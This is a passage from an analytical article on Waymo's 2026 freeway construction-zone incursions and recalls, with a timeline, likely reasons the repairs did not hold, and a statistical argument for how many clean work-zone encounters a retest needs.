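The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea beyond vehicles. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if someone has died. The Act set these rules to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate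 legislation, so Article 72 doesn't directly cover robotaxis.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Five months later, its cars began entering freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account as of 17 June, and the amended version of 2 July also describes the repair. The numbers for the later recalls come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

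| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
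| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install the repair |
| 25 June | Freeway service starts to resume |
| 29 June | All driverless vehicles have the repair |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more such events |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

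The April and May failures looked similar, but the cars had entered the construction zones in different ways. In Phoenix, they failed to recognise signs showing that a ramp was closed, while in the Bay Area they drove through a line of cones from the next lane. Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

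The June update addressed both causes. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones higher priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could better identify planned closures and remote workers could do more to help a car that had entered one.

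On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came upon a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police do this to clear debris or protect a crash scene. The Waymo tried to pass, briefly driving on the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

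California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV stressed the danger to construction workers, who may be standing in a lane they believe is closed. It told CBS News that the new incursions came after Waymo's corrective actions for the May events. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". By 18 November, Waymo had also stopped freeway service in its other cities.

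One of the November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo says none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, and it is still developing a repair. For now, it is keeping its cars off freeways, much as it narrowed their operating domain after the San Antonio flood. The other recall covers people who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed that repair on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

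Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo described the two recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology. After the June recall, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had followed the same pattern with school buses, floods and construction zones. Each time, it made a quick repair, continued to operate and then had more incidents. Repairing software before the paperwork is complete is reasonable, and often safer than waiting. The problem is the recurrences, because each time Waymo had judged its cars ready to continue and they then failed in public.

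It is harder to tell whether the June repair achieved anything. Waymo counted 13 events in just over five weeks of spring and 11 in just under six weeks of autumn. By autumn it had more cars and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin, so the rate per work zone may have fallen. The recall filed in November lists no events between the resumption in late June and 1 October. If there were none in those three months, the repair may have worked until a later software release or a new kind of closure stopped it from working. Waymo could answer this by publishing how many work zones its cars passed each month.

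### Why the repairs didn't hold

An incomplete diagnosis is the best-supported explanation. In April, Waymo improved its handling of freeway closures after cars had missed the signs for planned ones. Neither a better list of planned closures nor better perception does much for a car that recognises a construction zone but crosses the cones because it gives more weight to avoiding something else. Changing those priorities can't help if the car never recognises the zone. If engineers treat "entered a construction zone" as one fault, they could fix one cause and miss another.

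The school-bus evidence suggests that the failures had more than one cause. According to the recall filing, the cars stopped or were stopping and then drove on too early. Koopman says this doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. The Atlanta school district reported six cases "since May" 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The 20 August release can't have caused any that happened before it. The remote worker's wrong answer in January was another cause, and no change to the car's right-of-way software would have prevented it.

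A data collection effort in Austin may have had the same limitation. Waymo said it had met with the school district, "including on a collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", and was reviewing the results. Such recordings can help a car recognise that a bus is loading. They are less useful if the car already recognises this but then decides that it is blocking the bus. More violations followed on 12 and 14 January, but these don't prove that the recordings were useless, since Waymo may not yet have used the recordings to change the software.

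Another possibility is that engineers retested the repairs on cases too similar to the original failures. They can easily replay the Phoenix event with new software and run a thousand variations that move the closure sign or change the light. The car could pass them all without encountering a row of cones in the next lane. Waymo has not published its retests, so there is no direct evidence for this. But violations continued after the school-bus repair passed validation, so the tests either omitted the conditions that mattered or wrongly passed the software.

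Koopman also suspects that Waymo's software has become harder to correct. In end-to-end machine learning, developers train a system as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. To change how it responds to stop arms, they add examples and retrain it rather than edit a rule, and the retraining may also change how it behaves elsewhere. Koopman expects such systems to drive better in ordinary conditions but to be harder to correct in unusual cases. He offers this as speculation, because Waymo has disclosed little about how much it uses end-to-end learning.

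The August regression fits his suspicion, since a change to prediction disrupted the response to school buses. But changes to conventional software often break distant parts of a program too. Waymo's explanation was that a feature for clearing the way overrode the need to wait, which could equally describe a conflict between two parts that engineers had designed separately. There is stronger evidence that the diagnosis was incomplete, a problem that would exist with any kind of software.

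### How many clean work zones are enough

The rule that *n* clean trials exclude any failure rate above 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence, also applies to retesting. To show that a repaired car enters fewer than 1% of the closed work zones it meets, testers need about

3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 encounters

without a failure. If the car fails once, they need about 475 encounters in total to support the same claim. If engineers respond by changing the software again, they should restart the count for this behaviour.

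The encounters have to differ from one another. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May, so seven clean passes of one closure would also be much weaker evidence than seven independent tests. Suppose the layout of a closure determines whether the car fails, and testers drive past each of ten closures 30 times without a failure. Those 300 clean passes provide only ten independent results. At 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 26% of layouts, because a car that failed at 26% of layouts would still pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 5%).

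Even 300 varied encounters would only weed out very bad repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's fleet passed 1,000 freeway work zones a night in the autumn. The 11 events in 40 days would then give a failure rate of

11 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 0.03%.

Software with that failure rate would get through 300 encounters without a mistake about 92% of the time, so the version that led California to close its freeways to Waymo would probably have passed. To show that a fleet of this size would have fewer than one incursion a month, or one in 30,000 encounters, testers would need 90,000 encounters without a mistake.

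Testers can reduce this number by concentrating on the layouts most likely to cause trouble. Suppose all the failures happen where cones separate an open lane from a closed one, such layouts make up 1% of work zones, and the car fails at 3% of them. Overall, it again fails at 0.03% of work zones. Testers who choose work zones at random would need about 10,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If they tested only this layout, they would need about 100. A track crew could set out many versions with real cones, and a simulator could vary them further. But someone has to suspect the layout first, so a thorough diagnosis also reduces the number of encounters needed for the retest.

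Human drivers can make real encounters safer. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists in the cars, who can take over before a car reaches the workers. If 20 cars each pass five different closures a night, they will collect 300 encounters in three nights. One region may not have that many different closures, so the company may have to test in several.

The California DMV requires evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timetable, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It has not set a minimum number of encounters with each type of closure, but it could do so and choose some of the layouts itself. Engineers who have misunderstood a failure are likely to build the same misunderstanding into their retests, and an outside examiner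 might not share it.

Data from normal service can also show whether a repair has held, as Waymo's later school-bus record suggests. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. In Austin alone, it received 20 in about the first 15 weeks of the 2025 school year. At that rate, it would have received about 27 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. A count of zero would be unlikely if the expected total were above three, so the citation rate has probably fallen by almost 90% or more.

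The number of citations also depends on how many buses have cameras and how often Waymo's cars drive near them. Reuters reported that NHTSA opened its November 2026 query into the December 2025 recall because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo's clean record since March is compatible with this if those later incidents happened in the first few months after the repair. NHTSA is investigating their causes, which may show whether a later change solved the problem or the cars have met fewer buses.
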